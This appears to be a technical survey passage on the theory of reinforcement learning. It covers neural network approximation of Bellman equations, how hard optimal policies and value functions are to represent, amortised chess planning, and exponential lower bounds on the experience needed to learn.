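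### Sampling at several levels

Beck and colleagues sample possible futures from the state of interest instead of covering the whole space. If this is done naively, the number of samples also grows exponentially, but with the number of steps. With two actions and 100 sampled next states per action, looking ten steps ahead takes 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, samples.

Their remedy starts from value iteration. Let Q₀ be the immediate reward and Qₙ the result after n rounds. Computing Qₙ requires the average, over possible next states, of the largest value of Qₙ₋₁. Writing mₗ for the largest value of Qₗ at the next state, we can split this quantity into a starting value and a series of corrections:

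mₙ₋₁ = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (mₙ₋₁ − mₙ₋₂)

The early terms take little computation, so the method can average them over many samples. The later terms take more because each contains its own sampled futures, but they are small, since successive rounds of value iteration differ less and less, so a few samples are enough. The method uses Mⁿ⁻ˡ samples at level l, where M is a fixed whole number, so each level gets 1/M as many samples as the one before.

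Each level still multiplies the total computation, but the number of levels needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If each level halved the error and multiplied the computation by 100, the computation would grow as (1/ε)^6.6. This growth is steep, but the exponent does not depend on the number of variables, which affects only the computation needed to simulate a single step. The proof requires bounded rewards, finitely many actions and a discount factor that stays away from 1, but it does not require smoothness.

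### A network that imitates the sampling

Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025), in *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*, turned this algorithm into a theorem about the size of networks. They consider a family of MDPs, one for each number d of state variables, under these assumptions:

- All the MDPs share one finite set of actions and one discount factor γ.
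- The reward changes by at most a constant times the distance between two states, and its largest size grows at most polynomially with d.
- The next state is a function of the current state, the action and random noise. For any fixed noise, one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most η, where η < 1/γ.
- Networks can approximate the reward and the step function with a number of parameters that grows at most polynomially in d and 1/ε.

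Some ReLU network with at most c·dᶜ·ε⁻ᶜ parameters then approximates Q∗ with a root-mean-square error of at most ε over states drawn from a probability distribution μ. This holds for every d, every ε between 0 and 1, and every μ, with the same constant c.

The proof builds the network from the sampling method. It draws the random noise once and fixes it, so the noise becomes part of the weights. Copies of the networks for the step function and the reward then simulate the sampled futures, and further layers compute the averages. Taking the larger of two values needs only ReLU units:

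max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b) − max(0, −b)

Repeating this in pairs gives the largest of any number of values. Since the random method's squared error is small on average over the draws of noise, at least one draw gives an error no larger than that average, and the network uses that draw.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. Beck and colleagues' theorem requires M to be at least 4|A|²/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. For two actions at γ = 0.9, this is 1,600. Jentzen and colleagues' bound on the parameters contains the factor (4|A|M)²ⁿ, which for this M is about 160 million with one level and 2.7 × 10¹⁶ with two. A trained network may need far fewer parameters than these proof-based bounds suggest, so the theorem does not explain why networks of practical size work.

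### Accurate values on average, and the policy they produce

The 2025 theorem concerns values, so it doesn't by itself guarantee a good policy. The greedy bound 2ε/(1 − γ) requires the error to be small in every state, but the theorem bounds only the average error over μ. Suppose a network equals Q∗ except on a set of states with a probability of one in a million under μ, where it is wrong by 1. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.001. But if it overestimates the value of actions in those states, and of the actions that lead there, the greedy policy may go straight to those states.

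Choosing μ to match the states that the greedy policy visits would solve the problem, but that policy depends on the network, which depends on μ. If no state is more than C times as frequent under the greedy policy as under μ, the performance difference lemma still shows that the total loss is at most 2√C·ε/(1 − γ). With C = 100, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2. The bound therefore depends on coverage, as in fitted Q-iteration, even though no one has collected any data.

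The original sampling algorithm does not have this weakness. Beck and colleagues bound its expected squared error separately at each state. An agent that drew fresh samples before every decision would lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ) on average, whichever states it reached, but it would have to run the whole simulation at every step.

### Networks that represent the policy directly

*Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (Chen and Dang, 2026) proves a result about policies themselves, including discontinuous ones. In its setting, an agent acts a fixed number of times and balances reward against risk. One example is a retiree who decides each year how much to withdraw from savings and how to divide the rest between a risky and a risk-free asset. The objective is the expected total of withdrawals plus the average final wealth in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

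Let V be the best value that any permitted policy can achieve, and Vₙ the best value among networks of size n. The theorem is that Vₙ tends to V as n grows. The proof shows that Vₙ never exceeds V and eventually comes as close to V as we like.

The upper limit follows from the output layers. One layer keeps every withdrawal within the allowed range, and another produces portfolio shares that are positive and add up to 1. Every network policy is therefore permitted, so none can beat the best permitted policy.

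To prove the other direction, Chen and Dang take an optimal policy and a sequence of networks that approximate it. As in behaviour cloning, the difficulty is distribution shift, and the proof handles it one decision at a time.

1. Both policies start with the same wealth. Suppose that at some later decision their wealth is still close, with high probability.
2. Draw a narrow zone around the levels of wealth at which the optimal policy jumps. By assumption, optimal wealth lands exactly on a jump with probability zero, so a narrow enough zone contains it with a probability as small as we like.
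3. Outside the zone the optimal policy is continuous, so the universal approximation theorem applies and a large enough network chooses almost the same action.
4. The next state depends continuously on the current state and the action, so wealth is still close at the following decision.

After finitely many decisions, the two trajectories are close with high probability. The objective is continuous and bounded, so the rare cases where the trajectories are far apart hardly affect it, and the network's value approaches V. Vₙ is at least as large as this network's value, so it also approaches V.

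Chen and Dang tested this on a simulated retiree with savings of 1 million Australian dollars, a horizon of 30 years and annual withdrawals between 35,000 and 60,000. A fine grid gave a reference optimum of 1,605.22, in thousands of dollars. They trained each architecture 100 times and evaluated the policies on 2.56 million new scenarios. Networks with one hidden layer averaged 1,587.50 with two units and 1,591.86 with five. Networks with two layers of five units averaged 1,600.76, within 0.3 per cent of the reference. The largest of these policies has 108 weights. The optimal withdrawal switches between its lowest and highest levels at a threshold, and the network replaced the switch with a steep ramp, as in the walker's problem.

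The experiment illustrates the theorem but is not a severe test of it, because wealth and time are the only inputs and the curse of dimensionality does not arise. A second batch of 100 runs with the largest architecture and the same number of training scenarios averaged 1,606.06, so differences of a few units between architectures may not mean much. That average is also slightly above the reference value, which is an approximation and was still rising as the grid became finer.

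### Testing the premises

The smoothness condition η < 1/γ becomes stricter as the horizon grows. Let L be the steepest slope of Q∗ and c that of the reward. The Bellman equation gives L ≤ c + γηL, so L is at most c/(1 − γη) when γη is below 1. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 10c for η = 1 and 100c for η = 1.1. An unstable system that multiplies small differences by 1.2 per step satisfies the condition at γ = 0.8 but not at γ = 0.9. Systems that violate the condition can have optimal policies far more complex than their dynamics, as the next section explains.

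Chen and Dang's theorem allows unstable systems because its horizon is finite, but it gives no estimate of how large the network must be. It also assumes that wealth stays within fixed limits. Their experiment does not strictly satisfy this assumption because the simulated returns have no upper limit.

Finite action sets matter because the sampling method compares every action at every simulated step. If each of the robot arm's seven motors has ten settings, there are ten million actions, and M must be at least 4 × 10¹⁶ at γ = 0.9. The curse of dimensionality then returns because the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of motors. Chen and Dang's networks avoid this comparison by outputting continuous amounts directly.

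A suitable network can exist even if nobody knows the dynamics, but building Jentzen and colleagues' network would require good approximations of the dynamics and the reward. Chen and Dang generate their scenarios, including the test scenarios, from a model of returns fitted to Australian data from 1935 to 2024. The 0.3 per cent shortfall is therefore measured within the model and excludes any further loss a retiree would suffer from errors in it.

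Chen and Dang assume that training finds the best weights, though they acknowledge that gradient methods may not. Without this assumption, a trained policy still cannot beat the optimum, but it is not guaranteed to come close. In the runs that compared architectures, all 100 networks with one layer of five units trained on the same scenarios and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. On new scenarios, 32 of them missed the reference value by more than 1 per cent.

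## Why an optimal policy can be harder to represent than its environment

Jentzen and colleagues' theorem requires each step to multiply small differences between states by less than 1/γ. Dong and colleagues built an MDP in which each step doubles these differences, which breaks the condition whenever γ is above one half. The MDP's rules fit in a few lines, but the number of pieces in its optimal policy grows exponentially with the effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ).

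### An MDP that shifts binary digits

The state s is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Action 0 changes s to the fractional part of 2s, and action 1 changes it to the fractional part of 2s + κ, where κ = 2^(−H). The reward is 1 if s is at least one half and 0 otherwise, minus 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H) if the agent takes action 1.

The rules are easier to follow in binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. For example, 0.6875 is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 0.1011 in binary. Doubling s shifts every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crosses the point. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the first digit after the point is 1, which happens exactly when s is at least one half. Action 1 adds a 1 in the H-th place after the shift, which can turn a 0 far to the right of the point into a 1.

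When H = 4, γ = 0.75, κ = 1/16 and the fee is 0.211. At s = 0.6875, the fifth digit is 0.

| | Reward now | Next state | Next state in binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.0110 |
| Action 1 | 0.789 | 0.4375 | 0.0111 |

The two next states differ only in the fourth digit. That digit reaches the front four steps after the decision, and an agent that chose action 1 then earns an extra reward of 1. Discounted, that reward is worth 0.75⁴ = 0.316, so action 1 is better by 0.105 after the fee.

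If the fifth digit had been 1, the shift alone would have put a 1 in the fourth place. Adding another 1 there would have turned it into a 0 and carried, as adding 1 to 9 does in decimal. The optimal policy therefore takes action 1 when digit H + 1 is 0, and action 0 when it is 1.

That digit alternates between 0 and 1 across 2^(H+1) intervals of equal length, so the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces. This is 32 at H = 4, 2,048 at H = 10 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ at H = 100. The transition function of each action has at most three pieces for any H. The optimal value function is a fractal with no definite slope at any point.

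### Why an approximation does not escape the problem

The walker's policy in the previous section had a jump, but a simple ramp earned almost the same reward. In the digit-shift MDP, no simple policy comes that close to the optimum. An agent that always takes action 0 earns 1 on half of the steps, which is about 73 per cent of the optimum for large H. Dong and colleagues prove that earning even 92 per cent takes exponentially many pieces. Their argument for H above 500 is as follows.

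1. Divide the states into 2^H intervals of equal length. Within each one, digit H + 1 is 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half. A policy that takes the same action throughout an interval is therefore wrong in half of it.
2. In every second interval, a wrong action loses at least 0.366, so the average loss across the interval is at least 0.183.
3. The agent cannot steer clear of these intervals. Doubling spreads the states out, so under a policy with few pieces they stay almost evenly distributed, and at each of the first 10H steps the agent has at least a 49 per cent chance of being in one of the costly intervals.
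4. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is then at least 0.088H. No policy can earn more than H, so the shortfall exceeds 8 per cent.

At H = 1,000, this argument rules out every policy with fewer than about 5 × 10²⁹⁴ pieces. A network with three hidden layers would need about 10⁹⁸ units per layer. More generally, no network of fixed depth can earn 92 per cent of the optimum if its width grows only polynomially with H.

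### Adding depth or planning

In theory, additional layers solve the problem with a small network. Three ReLU units can double a number and drop its whole-number part, provided a steep ramp replaces the jump at one half. Repeating this layer H times moves binary digit H + 1 to the front, where the network can read it by comparing the number with one half. Starting from 0.6875, four such layers give 0.375, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the fifth digit is 0. The network grows only in proportion to H, and it can make an error only when an intermediate number lands on the ramp.

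Dong and colleagues tried a related design, in which H layers imitate successive rounds of value iteration, but found it hard to train even on a small example. The extra depth removed the approximation error but left an optimisation error.

Planning gives a similar gain without a deeper network. An agent with a model of the environment and a Q-function can simulate the possible sequences of k actions before acting, add up the rewards and use the Q-function to value what comes afterwards. In the digit-shift MDP, a Q-function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough for optimal play. With H = 10 and k = 5, that is 64 pieces, compared with 2,048 for acting directly. The five simulated steps shift the digits five places, so the Q-function depends on the sixth digit instead of the eleventh.

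The agent can use a smaller network, but it must run about 2^k simulations per decision to try every sequence. At every step, it recomputes what a larger network would have stored.

Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random MDPs, each with a one-dimensional state, a horizon of 10 and transition functions of at most four pieces. The optimal policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6 per cent of them. They designed a second generator to make the transitions fluctuate more, and 68.7 per cent of its MDPs had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

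Dong and colleagues then trained networks on one MDP whose optimal policy has 765 pieces. A Q-network with 16,384 hidden units had not reached near-optimal reward after a million episodes, while planning three steps ahead with a learned model came close to the optimum. They attribute the failure to limits on what the network can represent. But one hidden layer of that width can produce 16,385 pieces, more than a Q-function needs to induce this policy, so poor training may account for part of the failure.

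### Counting gates

The number of linear pieces is an awkward measure when a state consists of many separate bits. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, measured complexity with Boolean circuits, which compute an output from bits by means of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Four terms from complexity theory are needed here:

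- AC⁰ is the class of functions that circuits of fixed depth can compute with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the number of input bits. Each AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ is the same class with majority gates added, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- P-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P). Researchers believe that they need long chains of steps that cannot run in parallel.
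- NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time (the class NP). Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving them.

In Zhu and colleagues' simplest example, the state is a row of bits, each action flips two of them, and only the all-zero state gives a reward. Each action changes the number of 1s by two or leaves it the same, so the agent can get from 1001 to 0000 in one move but can never get there from 1011. The value V∗ is positive exactly when the number of 1s is even. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no AC⁰ circuit can compute this property, called parity. The transitions and rewards are in AC⁰. So is an optimal policy, because flipping the first two 1s is always a best move when there are at least two.

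Zhu and colleagues prove the same gap between model and value for a larger family of environments. A counter points to each bit in turn, and the agent can either use a step to flip that bit or move on. Once the counter has finished and the bits match a target pattern, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every remaining step. V∗ therefore determines how many bits were wrong at the start, and AC⁰ circuits cannot compute that number.

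But a neural network can count bits with a single weighted sum. Feng and Zhong point out that fixed-depth networks can represent the optimal values in this family, so the gap for circuits does not limit what networks can represent. They used harder problems to find a gap that applies to networks.

### Turning a formula into an MDP

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins three terms with "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. Feng and Zhong turn a formula with n variables and n clauses into an MDP in this way:

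1. The state contains the formula, the current setting of the variables and a step counter.
2. The agent's first action is either to give up, which pays 0.5 at the end, or to try.
3. If it tries, its next n actions set the variables one at a time.
4. It then receives 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

If a formula consists of the clauses (x or y or z), (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z), setting x to true and y and z to false satisfies all three, so the agent should try. If a formula contains both (x or x or x) and (not x or not x or not x), no setting satisfies it, so the agent should give up.

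Choosing the optimal first action therefore requires deciding whether the 3-SAT formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. Computing Q∗ requires the same, because trying is worth 1 if a solution exists and 0 if none does. The environment only has to change one bit, advance the counter and check a finished setting of the variables, all of which AC⁰ circuits can do. With 100 variables, a check covers 100 clauses, but there are about 10³⁰ possible settings.

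In a second construction, the optimal policy and its value function differ in how hard they are to represent. The state is a Boolean circuit of n gates, with each gate's output marked 0, 1 or unknown. Each action selects a gate, and the environment fills in that gate's output if the gate's inputs are known. The reward is 1 if the last gate outputs 1.

For example, suppose gate 1 is the constant 1, gate 2 is the constant 0, gate 3 is NOT gate 2, and gate 4 is gate 1 AND gate 3. The agent selects the gates in order, and gate 4 outputs 1. If gate 2 were 1, the same actions would still be optimal, but gate 4 would output 0. The agent can act well just by finding a gate whose inputs are known, but computing the value of the starting state requires evaluating the whole circuit, which is a P-complete problem.

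| | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT MDPs | AC⁰ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit-value MDPs | AC⁰ | AC⁰ | P-complete |
| Can a fixed-depth network of polynomial width represent it? | yes, in both | only in circuit-value MDPs | no, in both |

The last row applies to ReLU networks that store each number with about log n bits of precision. Feng and Zhong extend it to transformers, the architecture of most current language models. Both kinds of network can compute only functions in TC⁰, so the negative answers depend on TC⁰ being different from larger classes. The answers for 3-SAT MDPs assume that TC⁰ ≠ NP, and the answer for circuit-value MDPs assumes that TC⁰ ≠ P. Most complexity theorists believe both, but nobody had proved either when Feng and Zhong wrote, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) still treats the second as an assumption. Dong and colleagues'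 92 per cent theorem needs no unproved assumption.

### How far the ordering extends

Feng and Zhong propose a hierarchy in which the model is the easiest to represent, the optimal policy is harder, and the optimal value function Q∗ is the hardest. Part of this hierarchy holds for every MDP with a moderate number of actions: the policy is never much harder to represent than Q∗, because a TC⁰ circuit can pick the action with the largest Q∗.

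The model's place in the order is less certain because, as Dong and colleagues note, an environment can contain arbitrarily complicated detail that never affects the reward. A lift controller whose camera also overlooks a busy street can ignore the traffic, but a full model of its input would have to predict the traffic too. Feng and Zhong mention an extreme case, with complicated transitions and no rewards, and consider such MDPs untypical. Milder cases like the lift controller are probably common among agents that receive camera images.

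A policy can also be simple because the boundaries between its actions are simple. A shopkeeper might reorder whenever stock falls below a fixed level, even if the value of each stock level depends on demand, prices and storage costs. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives regularity conditions under which the number of actions limits the complexity of the policy, while the complexity of the value function can grow with the state space.

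The hard instances are also artificial. The 3-SAT result applies to policies that are right for every formula, and doesn't show how much reward a slightly wrong policy would lose. A policy that always gives up earns at least half the optimal reward on any formula, and a policy that recognises most of the formulas it meets could earn nearly all of it. The 92 per cent theorem is stronger here because it limits the reward itself.

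An agent with a simple model of its environment can still choose poor actions. An agent that knows the rules of a 3-SAT MDP perfectly still has to solve the formula, and no known method does this in polynomial time for every formula. Feng and Zhong count a failure to plan well with a model as optimisation error and leave it out of their comparison. Separately, a small class of models may take less data to learn.

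Measurements on simulated robots match the proposed order. Zhu and colleagues fitted networks with two hidden layers of 32 units to the transitions, rewards and Q-functions of five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In all five, the relative error was much larger for the Q-function than for the other two. Feng and Zhong also fitted the policy, using four tasks, several network sizes and datasets of 30,000 to 300,000 examples. In every configuration, the policy's error was smaller than the Q-function's but larger than the errors for the transitions and rewards.

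These measurements are weaker evidence than their consistency suggests. Nobody knows the true Q∗ for these tasks, so both teams used functions learned by a trained agent, and any noise in those functions makes them harder to fit. The transitions may also be easy to fit, because a robot moves little in one time step and copying the current state already gives a fair prediction.

Dong and colleagues looked for realistic tasks in which a large network could not represent a good Q-function. They found none among those they tested, which included turning a cube with a robot hand. With enough data, standard training matched the best known performance on each task. Four steps of planning did improve a simulated humanoid's performance considerably in their main experiments, but helped little with simpler robots.

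### Chess without search

A designer can avoid searching at every decision by running the search in advance and training a network to reproduce its answers, which is called amortised planning. Chess is a natural test because its rules are short but judging a position well usually takes a long search. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, and chess has only one board size, so experiments have to show how much of the search a practical network can replace.

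In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

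The largest network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, against 99.8 per cent for Stockfish. Memorisation cannot explain this, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The network's Lichess rating in fast games was 2895 against humans but 2299 against other programs. On this Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as many points as the opponent.

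Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included two systems trained by self-play, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. Each played in two versions, one that ran a search of 400 simulations per move and one that used only its value network.

| | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and Stockfish as its teacher | 2299 | 2711 |

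In each row, the player with search is rated more than 400 points higher. The network would be expected to score only about 8.5 per cent against its teacher, so it had learned much of what the search provides, but far from all of it.

Deeper networks generally solved more puzzles. With the number of parameters held constant, networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent of a smaller puzzle set, while those with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7 and 40.5 per cent. This fits the idea that planning needs many sequential steps, but the fall from 2 layers to 4 suggests that training also affected the results.

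Another comparison seems to contradict the hierarchy. Small networks that predicted the value of each move solved 83.3 per cent of the puzzles, while those that predicted Stockfish's chosen move solved 65.7 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to data, because each position provides one best move but a value for every legal move. The easiest object to represent may therefore not be the easiest to learn from the available data.

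The networks also had trouble finishing games they were winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 per cent, so mate in three looked no better than mate in five. A discount factor below 1 would have given the faster mate a higher value. Without one, the program could switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked completely winning, so the program still used some search.

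Later networks narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues designed a transformer around the geometry of the chessboard and trained it on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's networks learn to match how often the search visited each move, so they are another case of amortised planning.

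The new network has 191 million parameters. It reached a rating of 2374 when it chose a move in a single pass and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. The 2024 network is rated 2299 on the same scale. The single-pass version needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, about 1/56 as many as the 2024 network. Part of the earlier shortfall therefore came from the network's design and training, not from a limit on play without search.

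Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that copying a search has two drawbacks. The move a search visits most may not be the best one for a player that cannot search afterwards. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they under-represent the positions the network reaches by itself, a problem known in imitation learning as covariate shift. Miłosz and colleagues trained Monroe and colleagues' network further through self-play without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

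A version trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost about 260 rating points in games, so puzzle scores are a poor measure of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling these networks "grandmaster-level". The high ratings come from fast online games, and nobody had tested the networks at the slower time controls of serious tournaments.

Their skill also depends on positions resembling the training data. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the 2024 network drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. A chess engine that searches can apply the rules to an unfamiliar position, but a network without explicit search has only the evaluations that training built into its weights. This leaves open whether such networks also search internally.

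### Written steps and recurrence

A fixed-depth network can compute more by running repeatedly than in a single pass, if each run can use the results of the last. For example, Feng and Zhong proved that a fixed-depth network can represent both the optimal policy and the transition function of the circuit-value MDP. It can therefore select a gate whose inputs are known and compute that gate's output in one pass. If it records each output before running again, it can evaluate a circuit of n gates in n passes. This gives the optimal value, which no fixed-depth network of polynomial width can compute in a single pass if TC⁰ ≠ P.

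A language model that reasons in writing works this way. It passes the text through the same layers for every new token, and the tokens already written carry intermediate results forward. In the four-gate example, it could write "gate 3 is 1" and use that line to evaluate gate 4. For the digit-shift MDP, it could write 0.375, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 on successive lines and read the action from the last line. A model with 16 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 16,000 layers in sequence, although results can get from the last layer back to the first only through the text.

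A recurrent network reaches the same depth by applying one block of layers repeatedly, but the list of numbers it carries forward must be large enough to hold everything the calculation still needs. When the network is evaluating a circuit, this can include the outputs of many gates. A written record, by contrast, grows as the work proceeds.

*Bringing Value Models Back* applies the point to networks that estimate values during language model training. Estimating some values may take more sequential reasoning than a network can do in one pass.

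Extra steps of search, recurrence or written reasoning help only if there are enough of them to solve the problem. Trying every assignment of true and false to the variables of a 3-SAT formula takes up to about a million checks for 20 variables and 10³⁰ for 100. If P ≠ NP, no method using any of these kinds of steps can solve every 3-SAT formula in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of variables.

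The steps also have to be right, because even rare mistakes are likely to spoil a long calculation unless the model checks its work. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) found no language model that had reached competition level in chess through written reasoning by April 2026, though stronger models have appeared since. The same survey gives Stockfish, which searches before every move, a rating of 3652 among chess programs.

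## How much experience is needed to find a good policy

Suppose that a network can represent the optimal policy and that training finds the best weights for any data. Only statistical error remains, and a simple argument suggests that it should be small. Let φ(s, a) be a list of d known numbers, called features, that describe taking action a in state s. They could be the outputs of a network's last hidden layer. Assume that the optimal Q-function is a weighted sum of these features:

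Q∗(s, a) = θ₁·φ₁(s, a) + θ₂·φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_d·φ_d(s, a)

Researchers call this assumption linear realisability. Only the d weights are unknown, and d independent equations determine d unknowns, so about d examples should be enough, or somewhat more if they are noisy, however many states there are.

The argument is sound for tasks that last one step. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that a learner can find a nearly optimal action in such tasks with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with d. The argument fails in longer tasks because the learner has no examples of Q∗. To sample Q∗(s, a), an agent would have to take action a in state s and then act optimally until the end, which requires the policy it is trying to learn.

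The agent could work backwards instead. At the last step Q∗ is the expected reward, so regression can estimate it. That estimate provides targets for the step before, and so on. But the targets contain the errors of the estimate used to compute them, and may no longer be weighted sums of the features. In Weisz and colleagues' analysis of this method, the bound on the error grows by a factor of about 2 + √(2d) with each step back, where d is the number of features. For 50 features the factor is 12, which compounds to 62 billion over ten steps. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so cancelling this growth would take about 4 × 10²¹ times as many samples.

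### Hiding one choice among many

Three lower bounds show that no method can avoid this growth in every task. All three rely on the fact that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In d dimensions, one for each feature, at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another. If inner products up to some small number c are allowed, at least exp(c²d/8) vectors fit. At c = 0.1, a million vectors fit in about 11,000 dimensions and 10¹² fit in about 22,000, since doubling the number of features squares the number of vectors.

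Now suppose each action has its own feature vector, and the weights θ equal the vector of one hidden action. The hidden action has a value of 1, and every other action has a value between −0.1 and 0.1. A learner that could measure these small values exactly would still find θ after d measurements. Of the three lower bounds, one prevents this with approximation error, one with noise, and one by ending most episodes early.

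*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that approximation error can make a good policy hard to find. The task is a binary tree in which the agent turns left or right at each level and only one final state pays a reward. A tree with 50 levels has 2⁴⁹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, final states. Weighted sums of about 28,000 features can match the Q-function of every policy to within 0.1. The right weights even give an optimal policy, because they score the correct turn close to 1 and the wrong one close to 0. But the rewards on wrong paths are exactly 0, so the agent can't learn the weights from them. It has to try final states one by one, even if it has a complete map of the tree.

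Just 49 left-or-right choices describe the policy. One expert demonstration would reveal all of them, whereas trial and error takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ episodes on average. Du and colleagues conclude that imitation can require exponentially less data than reinforcement learning.

Their result left open whether exact realisability would help. Weisz and colleagues showed that it does not help if there are exponentially many actions. In their construction, the hidden action gives a clear reward whenever the agent takes it. Any other action leads further down a tree and gives no reward until the last step, when it gives 1 with a tiny probability. The difference in value between the hidden action and the rest grows with each step back towards the start. At c = 0.1 it grows by a factor of 4.5 per step, so a difference too small to detect at the last step becomes at least 1/4 at the first.

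With 20 steps, 10¹² actions and about 22,000 features, the probability of a reward at the last step is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The proof implies that any method that picks the right first action at least 72 per cent of the time in every version of the task needs at least about 70 billion samples on average. This holds even if the method can choose any state and action to sample.

### Why resetting a simulator helps

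Weisz and colleagues' construction requires the actions to be almost equally good at the last step. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) removes this requirement. In its task, the value of the best action exceeds that of the next best by at least 1/24 in every state, and Q∗ is still exactly linear.

The hidden action gives a reward between 1/6 and 1/2 and ends the episode. Repeating the previous action gives a safe reward of 1/8 and also ends it. Any other action gives a small penalty unrelated to the hidden action, and the episode continues with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. The rewards of these other actions depend on the weights only at the last step. An agent that has not found the hidden action reaches the last of 50 steps with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁹. About 8,000 features are enough to hide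 one action among 10¹², so the agent is also very unlikely to find it by luck.

A simulator that can start in any state solves this problem. The agent starts at the last step and estimates the weights there. Once its errors are smaller than half the gap, it knows the best action in every state at that step. It then moves one step back, tries an action and follows it with the best last action, so the total reward is a true sample of Q∗. Errors don't compound because the gap lets the agent find exactly correct actions at each stage before moving back.

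| Is there a fixed gap between the best and next best action? | Samples with a simulator that starts anywhere | Samples when every episode starts at the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| No | exponential | exponential |
| Yes | polynomial | exponential |

The weaker ability to return to states already visited would also be enough in this task. An agent that could save its position would need at most six attempts per step on average, or about 300 to reach the end. By contrast, Wang and colleagues note that a simulator hardly changes the known sample requirements when a task has few enough states to list.

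Both constructions use exponentially many actions. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, report that later lower bounds are still exponential in the smaller of d and the horizon, even though the number of actions grows only polynomially with d. These bounds assume that the learner sees features only for states it has sampled.

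### Conditions that make learning cheaper

Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that if transitions and rewards are deterministic and Q∗ is exactly linear, a learner needs to take a suboptimal action at most d times. The learner considers every set of weights that fits its experience and acts on the one that predicts the most reward. Its actions are optimal if it receives the predicted reward. Otherwise, it gains an equation independent of the earlier ones, which can happen at most d times.

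The problem can be hard when either half of the condition fails. Weisz and colleagues' construction has deterministic transitions, but noise in the last reward is enough to make it hard. In Du and colleagues' tree, which has no randomness, a small approximation error is enough.

Another remedy is to assume more about the environment, for example that it is a linear MDP, where the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the same features. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) reports that coming within ε of the optimum takes about d³H⁴/ε² episodes, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With ten features, ten steps and an error of 1 out of a possible 10, this is ten million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is a lot for such a small problem, but doubling the number of steps multiplies it by only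 16.

Linear MDPs are a special case of Bellman completeness, the condition that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the learner's class gives another function in the class. Under this condition, the backward method's new targets are functions the learner can fit, even when the estimate for the next step is wrong. Each regression still adds some sampling error, but it no longer multiplies the error from the next step by √d.

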